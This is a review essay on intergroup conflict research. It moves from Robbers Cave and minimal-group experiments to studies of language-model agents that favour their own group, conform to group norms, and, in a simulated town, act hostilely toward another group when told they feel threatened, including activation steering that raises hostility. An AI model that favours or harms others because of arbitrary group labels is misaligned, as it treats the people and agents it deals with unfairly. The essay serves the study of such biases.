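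In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) drew on interviews with former participants and staff to argue that the adults' influence went further. The team had picked athletic boys because it expected them to be more competitive. Staff photographed raids and were present while boys planned them. Perry also writes that staff supplied the matches for the flag burning, whereas Sherif and colleagues wrote in their book that one of the Eagles found them. Boys who see adults watch a raid without stopping it may conclude that raiding is part of the game. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who pointed out in 1976 that the staff were a third group in the experiments.

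An earlier camp, in 1953, ended before the researchers could complete the experiment. Boys who had become friends resented being put in different groups, and both teams accused the staff of favouritism. Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. When a winning team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a senior counsellor called the winners "soft". One boy then found a notebook of observations about the groups, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment.

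Accounts of why the camp ended differ in emphasis. Sherif and colleagues mention only that the boys blamed the camp's administration for the friction. Bazar, in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, reports that Sherif stopped the study because the boys had discovered the set-up. Bazar also describes interviews in Perry's book *The Lost Boys* (2018), in which several former campers said they felt lasting discomfort that they linked to their memories of the camps. The researchers had never told the boys about the experiment, and many learned of it only when Perry contacted them decades later.

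The 1953 camp shows that a contest for prizes is not always enough to create hostility between two groups. It does not refute realistic group conflict theory, because the boys had a real grievance against the staff, which could explain why they turned on the staff instead of each other. Friendships across the groups do not fully explain the lack of hostility between them, because the researchers had also separated friends in 1949 and conflict followed. In 1983, Tyerman and Spencer reported that patrols of Scouts who already knew each other well competed at a camp without comparable hostility.

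Before any contest had begun, the Rattlers heard the other group playing on "their" ball field and resented the intrusion. They may have seen the field as a scarce resource, or they may have disliked the others simply for belonging to another group.

### Favouritism without a contest

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested whether group membership alone would have such an effect. In experiments he published with Billig and colleagues in 1971, schoolboys from Bristol estimated numbers of dots or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned each boy to a group at random but told him the assignment was based on his answers. The groups had no history, never met as groups and had no contest to win.

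Each boy then privately divided small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and their group. He could not give anything to himself. In one version of the task, he chose one of 13 pairs of payments, including these three:

| | Largest lead | Equal | Most money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of his own group | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Member of the other group | 1 | 13 | 25 |

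A boy who wanted his own group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 and 25, which also gives the largest total to the two boys being paid. Many choices were instead closer to the pairs that put the boy's own group ahead, although his group then earned less. The boys also cared about fairness, and few chose the most extreme pair, 7 and 1. The result contradicts the idea that favouritism requires a conflict of interest, but not the claim that such a conflict makes groups hostile.

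Tajfel and John Turner explained the result with their 1979 social identity theory. According to the theory, people derive part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others. In the experiment, the boys could compare their groups only by money, so a lead of 6 could matter more to them than a payment of 19. In a 1998 review, Rubin and Hewstone found some support for the idea that favouring one's own group raises self-esteem, but little for the idea that low self-esteem leads people to favour their group.

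Other researchers object that the boys may have expected something in return. A boy could not pay himself, but the other boys decided his payment. If he expected members of a group to favour each other, he had a reason to favour his own group too. Two experiments tested this by changing who controlled a participant's payment. Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989) found that participants who depended entirely on the other group gave more to that group. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) paid some participants a fixed amount that nobody else could influence, and these participants did not favour their own group.

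A meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined 212 results on whether people cooperate more with their own group. They did, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (*d* = 0.32). The difference was 0.42 in games where each player's result depended on the others, but only 0.19 where one person simply gave and the other received. This suggests that expected reciprocity explains much of the favouritism, but perhaps not all of it. The favouritism came from extra generosity towards the person's own group rather than a wish to harm the other group, so it is poor evidence of hostility.

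### Threats to resources and threats to values

People can also feel threatened by a group that does not compete with them for anything material. Walter Stephan and Cookie Stephan's integrated threat theory, published in 2000, therefore distinguishes realistic threats, which are perceived dangers to a group's safety, power or resources (such as jobs), from symbolic threats, which are perceived dangers to its values or traditions. Either kind can increase prejudice even if the danger is imaginary, whereas Campbell's chain starts with an actual conflict. The original theory also included negative stereotypes and anxiety about meeting members of the other group.

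Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006) combined 95 samples in a meta-analysis of perceived threat and attitudes towards other groups. Negative attitudes had a correlation of about 0.42 with realistic threat and 0.45 with symbolic threat, so each kind of threat, taken alone, accounts for about a fifth of the variation in attitudes. Most of the data cannot show whether perceived threat causes negative attitudes or the reverse. For example, someone who already dislikes immigrants may be quicker to believe that they take jobs.

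Material competition can also lead to symbolic threat. After winning a baseball game, the Eagles decided that the Rattlers had lost because they swore too much, and that such "bad cussers" were not worth talking to. The boys had begun by competing for knives and were now also judging each other's morals. An experiment that measures only attitudes after a contest would miss this intermediate step, and Sherif's team did not measure perceived threat.

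### When contact helps

The failure of contact at Robbers Cave seems to conflict with a large body of later research. In 2006, Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies and found an average correlation of −0.21 between contact and prejudice (a *d* of roughly 0.4). The psychologist Gordon Allport had proposed in 1954 that contact works best when the groups cooperate and have equal status, common goals and the support of authorities. The correlation was −0.29 in samples where researchers had arranged such conditions and about −0.20 in the others. Shared goals therefore help but do not seem to be necessary.

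Many of these studies were surveys, and less prejudiced people may simply seek more contact. Random assignment removes this problem. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found only 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the effect at least a day later. The average effect was a *d* of 0.39, so the average person assigned to contact was less prejudiced than about 65% of the comparison group. Effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were weaker.

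These findings conflict with Sherif's less directly than they seem to. The groups at Robbers Cave had just spent days competing for prizes, and they met as groups. Most people in contact studies were not competing at the time, and many met as individuals. Contact may reduce ordinary prejudice but fail to end hostility that competition has just produced.

### Five testable predictions

Researchers can test the following predictions on groups of people or language-model agents. In each test, they should randomly assign groups to conditions and count each pair of groups, rather than each member, as one observation.

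1. **Competition raises hostility.** Pairs of groups that compete for a prize only one can win will harm each other more than pairs in which both groups can win the same prize. The harm must bring no advantage in the contest, because otherwise it may just be a way to win.
2. **Competition raises solidarity within the group.** Members of competing groups will give up more of their own payoff for their group than members of groups that do the same task without a rival. Researchers should measure this before and after the contest, and report winners and losers separately.
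3. **A label alone produces favouritism.** With no contest or shared history, members will give more to someone with their own label than to a comparable person with another label. Their own payoff must be fixed, so that they cannot expect anything in return. The preference should also follow the label when the experimenter swaps it.
4. **Contact alone does not end competitive hostility.** After a contest, groups that meet without a common task will still be more hostile than comparable groups that never competed. A modest drop in hostility would be compatible with this prediction, but a return to the level of the groups that never competed would not.
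5. **Shared goals reduce it.** Groups that need each other to reach a goal will become less hostile than groups that have the same amount of contact and can earn the same reward separately. The difference must persist in a later task where cooperation no longer pays, since even hostile groups may work together for as long as they need each other.

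## Why agents favour their own group

The schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments favoured their own group even though membership meant nothing and the groups were not competing. Language-model agents with equally meaningless labels often do the same. They may be responding to the label itself, or to how members of each group have treated them so far. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates these two causes and finds that their relative importance depends on whether giving leaves the agent with less.

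### Labelled agents when giving is free

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents in two groups a version of Tajfel's task. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, and more points for one recipient meant fewer for the other. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose divisions near the middle. When the recipients belonged to different groups, the agents shifted towards divisions that favoured the member of their own group. The shift disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human, so the effect depends on who the agents think the outsiders are.

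In Lee (2026), *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, twenty agents, each with the invented label Kappa or Tilon, took 500 turns in total. On each turn, a program chose one agent and a random target, and the agent could compliment, cooperate with, offer an alliance to, gossip to or criticise the target, or stay neutral. The program converted these acts into trust scores between 0 and 1, which the agents saw in later prompts. Agents trusted both groups equally when the labels were hidden, but with visible labels, all six models treated their own group better. By the end, their trust scores for their own group were 0.014 to 0.100 higher than for the other group. They did not criticise outsiders more often. Qwen3, the most biased model, stayed neutral towards outsiders 30 percentage points more often than towards its own group, and it complimented and cooperated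 with its own group more.

Each agent acted only 25 times, or about 1.3 times towards each of the others, so it had little history with any of them. The label therefore probably explains more of Lee's result than past treatment does, although the trust scores don't separate the two.

Lee's agents gave up nothing when they complimented another agent, and Wang and colleagues' agents could not keep any points. Lee also tried limiting each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers per ten of its own turns. Bias did not rise significantly in any model, but the agents still had nothing to keep for themselves. According to Chen, the deciding agent gave up nothing in any published minimal-group experiment on language models that she could find. This may be slightly too broad, because in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) examined how group identity affects GPT-4's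 willingness to benefit others at a loss to itself, and found that it treated insiders and outsiders differently.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 23.8% of cases in one version of the experiment, but in only about 2% when the prompt gave it an agreeable or disagreeable personality. An average over the remaining answers could be misleading if the model refuses most often when it would otherwise have divided the points equally. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) uses similar personas instead of arbitrary labels to define groups, which makes favouritism harder to interpret because an agent may have a reason to trust a similar agent that it would not have for one that shares a random label.

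### The cue effect and the history effect

Chen's basic experiment puts eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent's log records what it gave, what it received and from whom, and which group everyone belongs to. Afterwards, the agent makes a series of decisions about two candidates, one from each group, without remembering its earlier answers in the series. Chen compares pairs of decisions that differ in only one respect, such as whether the labels are visible.

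Favouritism is the number of points the agent gives to the candidate from its own group minus the number it gives to the other candidate. Two differences then separate the causes:

- *cue effect* = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither;
- *history effect* = favouritism with labels and a history − favouritism with labels but no history.

Chen ran both comparisons in two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep some for itself. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, with 95% confidence intervals:

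| | Giving is free | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| Cue effect | 6.23 (5.27 to 7.19) | 1.84 (1.41 to 2.27) |
| History effect | 0.42 (−0.86 to 1.69) | 3.77 (2.95 to 4.59) |
| Both together | 6.65 | 5.61 |

For an agent that would otherwise split the points equally, a cue effect of 6.23 means giving about 8.1 points to its own group's candidate and 1.9 to the other. Total favouritism is similar in both versions, but the label accounts for nearly all of it when giving takes nothing from the agent, while history accounts for two thirds when the agent can keep points.

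The experiment covered fifteen OpenAI models and, for the most important tests, three of Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows nine of them.

| | Cue effect, free | History effect, free | Cue effect, can keep | History effect, can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
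| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When agents could keep points, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect also grew with the length of the history. It was close to its maximum after two rounds in Terra, but was still rising after ten in GPT-4.1 and o3.

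### What changes when agents can keep points

Chen attributes the small history effects in the free version to a ceiling. Terra's label effect was 9.57, which left almost no room for history to increase it. The label influenced o3 less, and history added 5.29 points even though giving was free. The explanation fits GPT-4.1-mini less well, because its favouritism could still have risen by more than 3 points. But a ceiling means that an experiment with free giving can miss the effect of history in models that already give nearly everything to their own group.

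The wording of the free task also contributes to the large label effect. The prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted this sentence, agents gave all ten points to one candidate in a quarter of decisions, down from more than half. When she let agents keep points, that share fell to zero, and agents kept about four points on average.

An agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide, so its favouritism, measured in points, shrinks even if its preference stays the same. For GPT-4.1-mini, this alone would reduce a label effect of 6.23 to 3.7. The effect fell to 1.84, so the agent must also have divided the remaining points more equally. Perhaps it did so because it could have kept any point it gave away, or because it now had three recipients to consider, including itself. An option to throw points away, or give them to someone without a label,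 would help to distinguish these explanations.

The history effect has a similar complication, because agents became more generous after ten rounds. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history, but at most 2.8 with a history. Suppose an agent first keeps 4 of its ten points and gives 3.9 to its own group's candidate and 2.1 to the other, a difference of 1.8. If it later gives away all ten in the same proportion, the difference rises to 3. Greater generosity could therefore explain at most about a third of GPT-4.1-mini's history effect.

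An agent that can keep points loses some whenever it gives them away, but it loses no more by favouring its own group. Giving 4 points to its own group and 2 to the other uses the same 6 points as giving 3 to each. Chen's results show whether agents still discriminate when they could keep the points instead, but not how many points they would give up to do so. An experimenter could measure this by making agents give up more of their own points for each point an insider receives than for each point an outsider receives.

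### Favouritism under scripted histories

To find out how history produces favouritism, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with invented records. In one script, each group favoured itself; in another, everybody shared equally; in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group generally favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's group had been stingy towards the agent, while the outside candidate had been generous. The table shows the favouritism that followed when labels were hidden and agents could keep points. Negative values mean the agent favoured the outsider.

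| | Groups favour themselves | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
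| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism was at most 1.6 points under equal sharing and became negative in all 18 models when the agent's own group had favoured the other group. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group. Neither a fixed loyalty to their own group nor simply acting out what they have read about minimal-group experiments would produce the reversal.

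When the individual's record conflicted with the group's, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. Visible labels moved some models of middling ability back towards their own group. GPT-4.1, for example, went from −1.6 to +0.5. Individual records also matter in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), in which agents repeatedly play *Avalon*, a game of hidden loyalties. Agents that could remember earlier games developed reputations for individual players and used them when forming coalitions.

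### Conformity or repayment

Another possible explanation is that agents given scripted histories repay whoever was generous to them. An agent's log contains only the allocations it made or received, so the agent learns how its group behaves largely from how members treat it. If each group favours itself, insiders have given the agent more than outsiders have, so an agent that repays generosity will favour insiders even if it follows no group norm. Expected reciprocity raised the same problem in experiments on people.

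Two of Chen's other tests help show whether agents favour their group to repay it. In one, the log contained only the agent's own past allocations, so the agent had received nothing to repay. Most models still favoured their group by about 5 points or more, although they may just have been continuing their own past behaviour. In the other, Chen introduced two labelled strangers who had not yet interacted with anyone. After ten live rounds, history raised GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism between the strangers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between familiar candidates. The agent could not have been repaying the strangers, but its log recorded that they had joined the community, so the agent may have expected them to treat it as their groups had.

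Labels are necessary for this transfer. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had recognised individuals, and without names or labels they could not connect a candidate to the log. With labels visible, new names made no difference in 11 models.

An experiment in which agents had nothing to repay also provides evidence for conformity. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. When the researchers assigned a model to Group Blue, it adopted the wrong answer in 16.4% of cases if the others were also Blue and 4.2% if they were Green. The experiments on meaningless opinions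 showed that agents often follow a majority, and here a meaningless label affected which majority they followed.

However, the effect on answers is much smaller than the effect Chen found on points, and it comes mostly from resistance to outsiders. When the models reasoned before answering, the corresponding rates were 6.7% without labels, 8.0% with a Blue majority and 4.8% with a Green one. Chen could test the repayment explanation more directly with a script in which both groups treat the agent equally, but the agent sees members of each group favour their own group when they deal with each other.

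### Why three models shared equally

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies in the live experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them almost evenly. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the newest models no longer favour their own group.

Astra split equally in the live rounds but favoured its own group by 5.61 points under the script in which groups favoured themselves. Chen argues that the live rounds stayed equal because Astra began with equal splits and therefore saw only equal splits. When its log showed only its own past favouritism, Astra still shared almost equally (0.23 points), but when the log showed only other agents' behaviour, it favoured its group by 4.96. Chen calls Astra a "pure conformist", but an agent that repays generosity would behave in the same way. The two explanations predicted opposite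 choices in the script with a stingy insider and a generous outsider, and there Astra favoured the outsider by 7.51, as an agent that repays generosity would.

Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra, but Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders while hardly copying favouritism towards insiders. Conformity alone cannot explain this asymmetry, and Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. A test using only live rounds would put all three models in the same category, although Astra and Sonnet might behave quite differently in a society where others already favour their own groups.

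### Betrayal and repair

Chen then continued the agents' histories with five scripted rounds in which two named members of the agent's own group mistreated it while the rest went along. Afterwards, all 15 OpenAI models rated their identification with their own group lower than their identification with the other group. In 12 of the models, the agents also gave much less to members of their own group who had not led the mistreatment. They mostly kept the points for themselves instead of giving them to the other group.

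In the next round, the offenders apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. The reprimand did the most to restore favouritism towards the group in 14 of 15 models. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, Terra favoured its own group by 9.3 points with a reprimand, 6.9 with the points returned, 6.1 with an apology and 2.3 with no response. The stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing.

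Chen sees the success of the reprimand as evidence for conformity, since a reprimand shows the agent what the group approves of. But the rest of the group had gone along with the mistreatment until the reprimand changed their conduct. An agent that judges each member by that member's behaviour would also treat them better afterwards.

A single member's conduct hardly affected how agents treated the rest of the group. When one member cheated in a tournament, agents in 14 of 15 models gave that member nothing, but gifts to uninvolved members barely changed. Chen had expected agents to become more generous to the whole group when a winner shared the prize with it, but they did not. She suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour. This is plausible, but she proposed it after seeing the result.

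### Paying to leave and accepting an invitation

Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well. In a version with three groups, they could leave for 3 of their 10 points. In 13 of the 15 models, no agent paid to leave without a reason, but after a betrayal by their own group, 92% to 100% paid in 14 models. (Hostility from another group had less uniform effects.)

In another version, the groups had unequal wealth, and each agent could switch groups for free and take its own wealth along. Eight models never switched, and six more switched in at most 10% of cases. Some models switched more often when the richest other group invited them. GPT-4o-mini accepted this invitation every time and GPT-4o in 93% of cases, but GPT-5.4, Terra and o3 accepted in at most 3%, and the three Claude models almost never accepted.

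Nobody offered the agents money to leave their group, so the experiment did not test Chen's conclusion that an established group "cannot be bought". Moving did not increase an agent's wealth, and in 11 of 15 models, members gave an established colleague about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. An agent that cared only about its own points would have had good reason to stay. To test the conclusion, the experimenter would have to let an outsider make a better offer, as C did to B in the majority game.

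### Different wording and eight societies

Chen repeated the comparison with four wordings of the prompt. When agents could keep points, the label effect stayed small with every wording, but the history effect was less stable. When the prompt was written in plain prose, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10, so the worked example above holds only for some wordings. GPT-4o's fell from 2.45 to 0.58. In the nine stronger models, the history effect remained above 2 points with every wording, and Chen limits her strongest claim to these models.

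The study includes about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls, but each comparison in the main experiment uses only eight societies per model, and those on betrayal and changing groups use six. Chen rightly counts societies rather than agents, because members of one society influence each other's histories. Eight societies are enough to establish an effect as large as Terra's 7.75 points (confidence interval 7.41 to 8.09), but too few to rule out small effects, such as a history effect of a point or more in GPT-4.1-mini when giving is free. Running more societies with the same prompt would narrow these intervals but would not address the results' sensitivity to the prompt's wording.

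### How favouritism can hold a coalition together

Favouritism can keep an ally from accepting a better offer. In the majority game, A and B divide 12 units equally, and C offers B 7 units to change sides. Suppose B values each unit that A receives at a fraction w of one of its own. Staying is worth 6 + 6w to B and leaving is worth 7, so B stays if w is greater than 1/6. If w is 1/2, C must offer B more than 9 units to break the alliance. C would still gain by doing so, but would keep less than 3 units.

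This loyalty would probably depend on how A behaves. Chen's stronger models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, so an ally that takes too much could lose its partner even if they share a label. The smaller models still favoured the stingy insider, so they might be easier to exploit.

Agents that favour their own group do not necessarily form a coalition, because they may not be coordinating or have any gain to share. Suppose there are two groups of four agents, Blue and Gold, and each agent has 10 points to give away. If all the agents split their points equally between the groups, each receives 10 on average. The average is the same if they all give only to their own group, so neither group gains when both favour their own. If only the Blue agents favour their own group and the Gold agents still split equally, each Blue agent receives 15 points on average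 and each Gold agent 5. The Blue agents then gain at the Gold agents' expense, but each could be following the same habit without coordinating with the others.

Chen's agents also switched loyalty when their group label changed, which suggests favouritism rather than a coalition. After moving to another group, 14 of 15 models favoured a stranger from the new group over a stranger from the old one. But some models, including o3, kept rewarding former colleagues who had treated them well.

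Favouritism by some agents does not always divide a larger population by group label. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated societies of 100 agents that learn opinions from each other and trust those they agree with. The researchers gave some agents a bias that made messages from their own group seem more agreeable. Depending on how strong and how common the bias was, the agents could divide along group lines or form two camps unrelated to the labels. Because the researchers programmed the bias, the simulation cannot show how strong it is in language models.

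## Whether resource threats turn groups of agents against each other

In the experiments on labels, agents mostly treated outsiders less well without attacking them. Realistic group conflict theory goes further and predicts that competition over scarce resources will lead groups to harm each other. The closest test with language models is in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated town whose residents believe that another group threatens them.

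### Four versions of one town

The town had a café, a pub and shops. Its 25 residents were agents, each with a name, a personality and a daily routine. They made their own plans, moved around, talked to anyone they met and kept a record of what had happened to them. The researchers divided them at random into Group A, with 12 members, and Group B, with 13, and gave the groups no history or values of their own.

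The researchers then inserted statements about the other group into every agent's perceptions and memories and repeated them throughout three simulated days. To create realistic threat, they told agents that they strongly felt threatened by the other group, both economically and physically. To create symbolic threat, they told agents that the other group threatened their values and traditions. To switch a threat off, they told agents that they did not feel threatened in that way. The four versions of the town had realistic threat, symbolic threat, both or neither. Each version ran ten times, and the 40 runs produced 527,387 actions. Another language model judged which actions were hostile towards the other group. In one hostile action, an agent interrupted a discussion to present his plan for dismantling Group B.

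All residents ran on Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 showed no hostility or refused to produce it. The results therefore describe a model that the researchers chose because it would produce hostile responses.

### How much each threat raised hostility

The main regression estimates how each threat changed the hourly rate of hostile actions, relative to all actions, while holding the other factors constant. It models the logarithm of the rate, so a coefficient b multiplies the rate by e^b. The coefficient for realistic threat is 0.33, which corresponds to a 39% increase in the rate (e^0.33 ≈ 1.39).

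| | Coefficient | Change in the rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat | 0.33 | +39% |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 | +17% |
| Interaction of the two threats | −0.15 | −14% |
| Non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour | −0.46 | −37% |

The interaction term adjusts for towns that faced both threats. At −0.15, it almost cancels the 0.16 for symbolic threat, so towns with both threats were about as hostile as towns with realistic threat alone.

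It is unclear how large a "unit" of threat is. Adding a threat is a change of one unit if the researchers coded its absence as 0 and its presence as 1, but two units if they used −1 and 1. With the second coding, the same coefficients imply much larger effects. The table shows the rate of hostile actions as a multiple of the rate in a town with neither threat.

| Coding | Realistic threat only | Symbolic threat only | Both |
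|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| −1 and 1 | 2.61 | 1.86 | 2.66 |

The second coding fits the standard errors better. If the threats were coded 0 and 1, the standard error for the interaction would be about 1.4 times as large as those for the two threats, but all three are 0.06. Realistic threat therefore probably more than doubled the rate of hostile actions.

That rate was low to begin with. A second regression, for the town as a whole, implies roughly one hostile action per 1,000 actions under average conditions. The regression for individual agents implies a rate about 18 times lower for a typical agent. This suggests that a few agents committed most of the hostile acts, which would make the results weak evidence for a theory about whole groups. The correlation between realistic threat and an agent's own rate of hostility was only 0.05. Correlations tend to be low when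 most agents rarely or never do something, but this one still suggests that personality mattered far more than the threat.

Hostility peaked early and then tended to fall, although the statements about threat never stopped. Hostile actions in one hour hardly predicted more in the next (a coefficient of 0.04), whereas at Robbers Cave each raid gave the other group a reason to retaliate.

### What happened to in-group bias

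The researchers regularly asked a copy of each agent whether members of its own group were more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind than members of the other. Using a copy kept the questions from influencing the agent's behaviour. Both threats increased this bias, but here symbolic threat had the larger coefficient (0.39, versus 0.28 for realistic threat). In a separate hiring scenario, the agents were also less likely to invite or hire outsiders, and both threats widened the gap.

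Greater bias in one hour predicted more hostile actions in the next. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that symbolic threat led to hostility entirely through bias (estimated direct effect 0.00), while realistic threat also had a direct effect (0.17). However, the interval for symbolic threat runs from −0.21 to 0.21, which includes 0.17, so the data are compatible with equal direct effects. The researchers also observed bias without manipulating it, so something else may have raised both bias and hostility.

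Threat affected agents' language more than their actions. The coefficients for hateful language were 0.98 for realistic threat and 0.46 for symbolic threat. Agents that used more hateful language did not commit more hostile acts in the following hour.

### Contact, segregation and majorities

The coefficient of −0.46 links friendly contact to less hostility, but the contact may not be the cause. The researchers did not decide which agents would meet, and an agent that was in a peaceful mood or busy with its job may have had both more harmless contact and fewer hostile acts. The measure may also create part of the link, because the researchers divided hostile actions by all actions, including harmless conversations, and contact in one hour predicted contact in the next. Contact had no measurable effect on in-group bias or hateful language in the main simulations, as one would expect if it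 had not changed how agents saw the other group.

In another 160 simulations, the researchers varied where the groups lived and how large they were. In segregated towns, members of the same group lived near each other. In unequal towns, one group had 20 members and the other had five. The agents had to notice these conditions for themselves.

For the town as a whole, the coefficients were −0.95 for segregation, 0.51 for membership of the majority and 1.03 for their interaction. Segregation made minority agents much less hostile but barely changed the hostility of majority agents (−0.95 + 1.03 = 0.08). Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that hostility concentrates in the majority, particularly under segregation.

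A simpler explanation is that the minority may have been peaceful because of who lived in that part of town. The researchers created segregation by grouping agents by the location of their homes, so mostly the same residents probably ended up together in every segregated run. This could explain the result if a few personalities account for most of the hostility. None of the three effects is statistically significant in the regression for individual agents, which allows for lasting differences between them.

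Majority agents also expressed slightly less in-group bias than minority agents, so bias cannot explain why the majority would be more hostile. Chen found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1-mini in societies of three and nine members. Shared history raised favouritism by 5.8 points in the minority and 4.3 in the majority.

Segregation is also a rough test of whether contact prevents hostility, because the researchers imposed it and it reduced contact between the groups. Hostility in the town fell, whereas it should have risen if contact prevents hostility. This does not refute the benefits of contact, since agents in segregated towns also had fewer outsiders nearby to be hostile to.

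### Reading and steering the model's activations

Abdurahman and colleagues also recorded the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. They did this for 120 short scenes in which another group threatened the reader's safety or resources, and for 120 similar scenes in which it did not. In one threatening scene, a group blocked the entrance to a subway station, while in a harmless one, a group organised escorts for people travelling at night.

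Subtracting the average activations for the harmless scenes from those for the threatening scenes gives a direction, v, which the researchers scaled to length 1. They could then score any new text by how far its activations h point in that direction:

score = v · h.

New scenes with realistic threats scored 2.9 standard deviations higher than similar harmless scenes. Symbolic threats had their own direction, and the difference there was 1.25 standard deviations. The statements used in the town also activated the intended directions.

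A score shows only that the model distinguishes threatening texts from harmless ones. To test whether the activations affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the model was writing:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α steers the model towards the state, and a negative one steers it away. The model responded to everyday encounters with a member of Group B, such as being bumped on the shoulder and receiving an apology. The prompts mentioned no threat. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (friendly) through 2 (neutral) and 3 (mildly hostile) to 5 (extremely hostile).

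| State | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.40 | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Realistic threat | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.70 |

Steering towards hostility had a large effect, but this direction came from responses that the model had written under instructions to be hostile or non-hostile, so adding it is much like repeating the instruction. The directions for the two threats came from the statements in the town. Steering towards the threats raised the hostility ratings by 0.28 and 0.37 points, but the average response was still friendlier than neutral.

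Symbolic threat also had the larger effect under steering, whereas realistic threat had mattered more in the town. The steering results therefore support a causal link between activations associated with threat and less friendly behaviour, but not the claim that realistic threat is the stronger cause. Steering in an unpleasant direction unrelated to threat, such as disappointment, would help show whether the effect is specific to threat.

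### What a belief about threat leaves out

In Campbell's account, competition leads to perceived threat, which leads to hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues skipped the competition and gave agents the perception of threat directly. Nothing in the town became scarcer, neither group could gain at the other's expense, and the town contained no evidence of the economic threat for agents to find.

Since there was no contest in the town, hostile acts could not have been a means of winning one. This makes the town a better test of whether perceived threat produces hostility than a game in which attacking a rival earns points. But it cannot show whether agents competing for computing power or customers would come to see each other as threats.

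The realistic threat also combined economic and physical danger, so every agent given the economic statement was given the physical one too. People who fear an attack may become hostile even when they have plenty of resources. Testing the effect of a resource threat alone would require giving agents the economic statement without the physical one.

The comparison condition was not neutral either, because it told agents that they did not feel threatened. This reassurance may have made them friendlier, which could explain some of the difference between the towns. Adding a town where agents were told nothing about feeling threatened would show how much of the difference it explains.

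When the researchers asked agents how threatened they felt, the agents answered close to 7 on a seven-point scale if the statements described them as threatened and close to 1 if not. The researchers take this as confirmation that the manipulation worked. It also shows how closely the agents followed their descriptions, and an agent playing a frightened resident may be hostile because such characters are hostile in stories.

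### Whether agents act out published psychology

Agents could be copying such behaviour from research on group conflict as well as from stories. That research is probably in their training data, and Abdurahman and colleagues adapted their statements from a published questionnaire on perceived threat. An agent might recognise the kind of experiment and do what subjects usually do.

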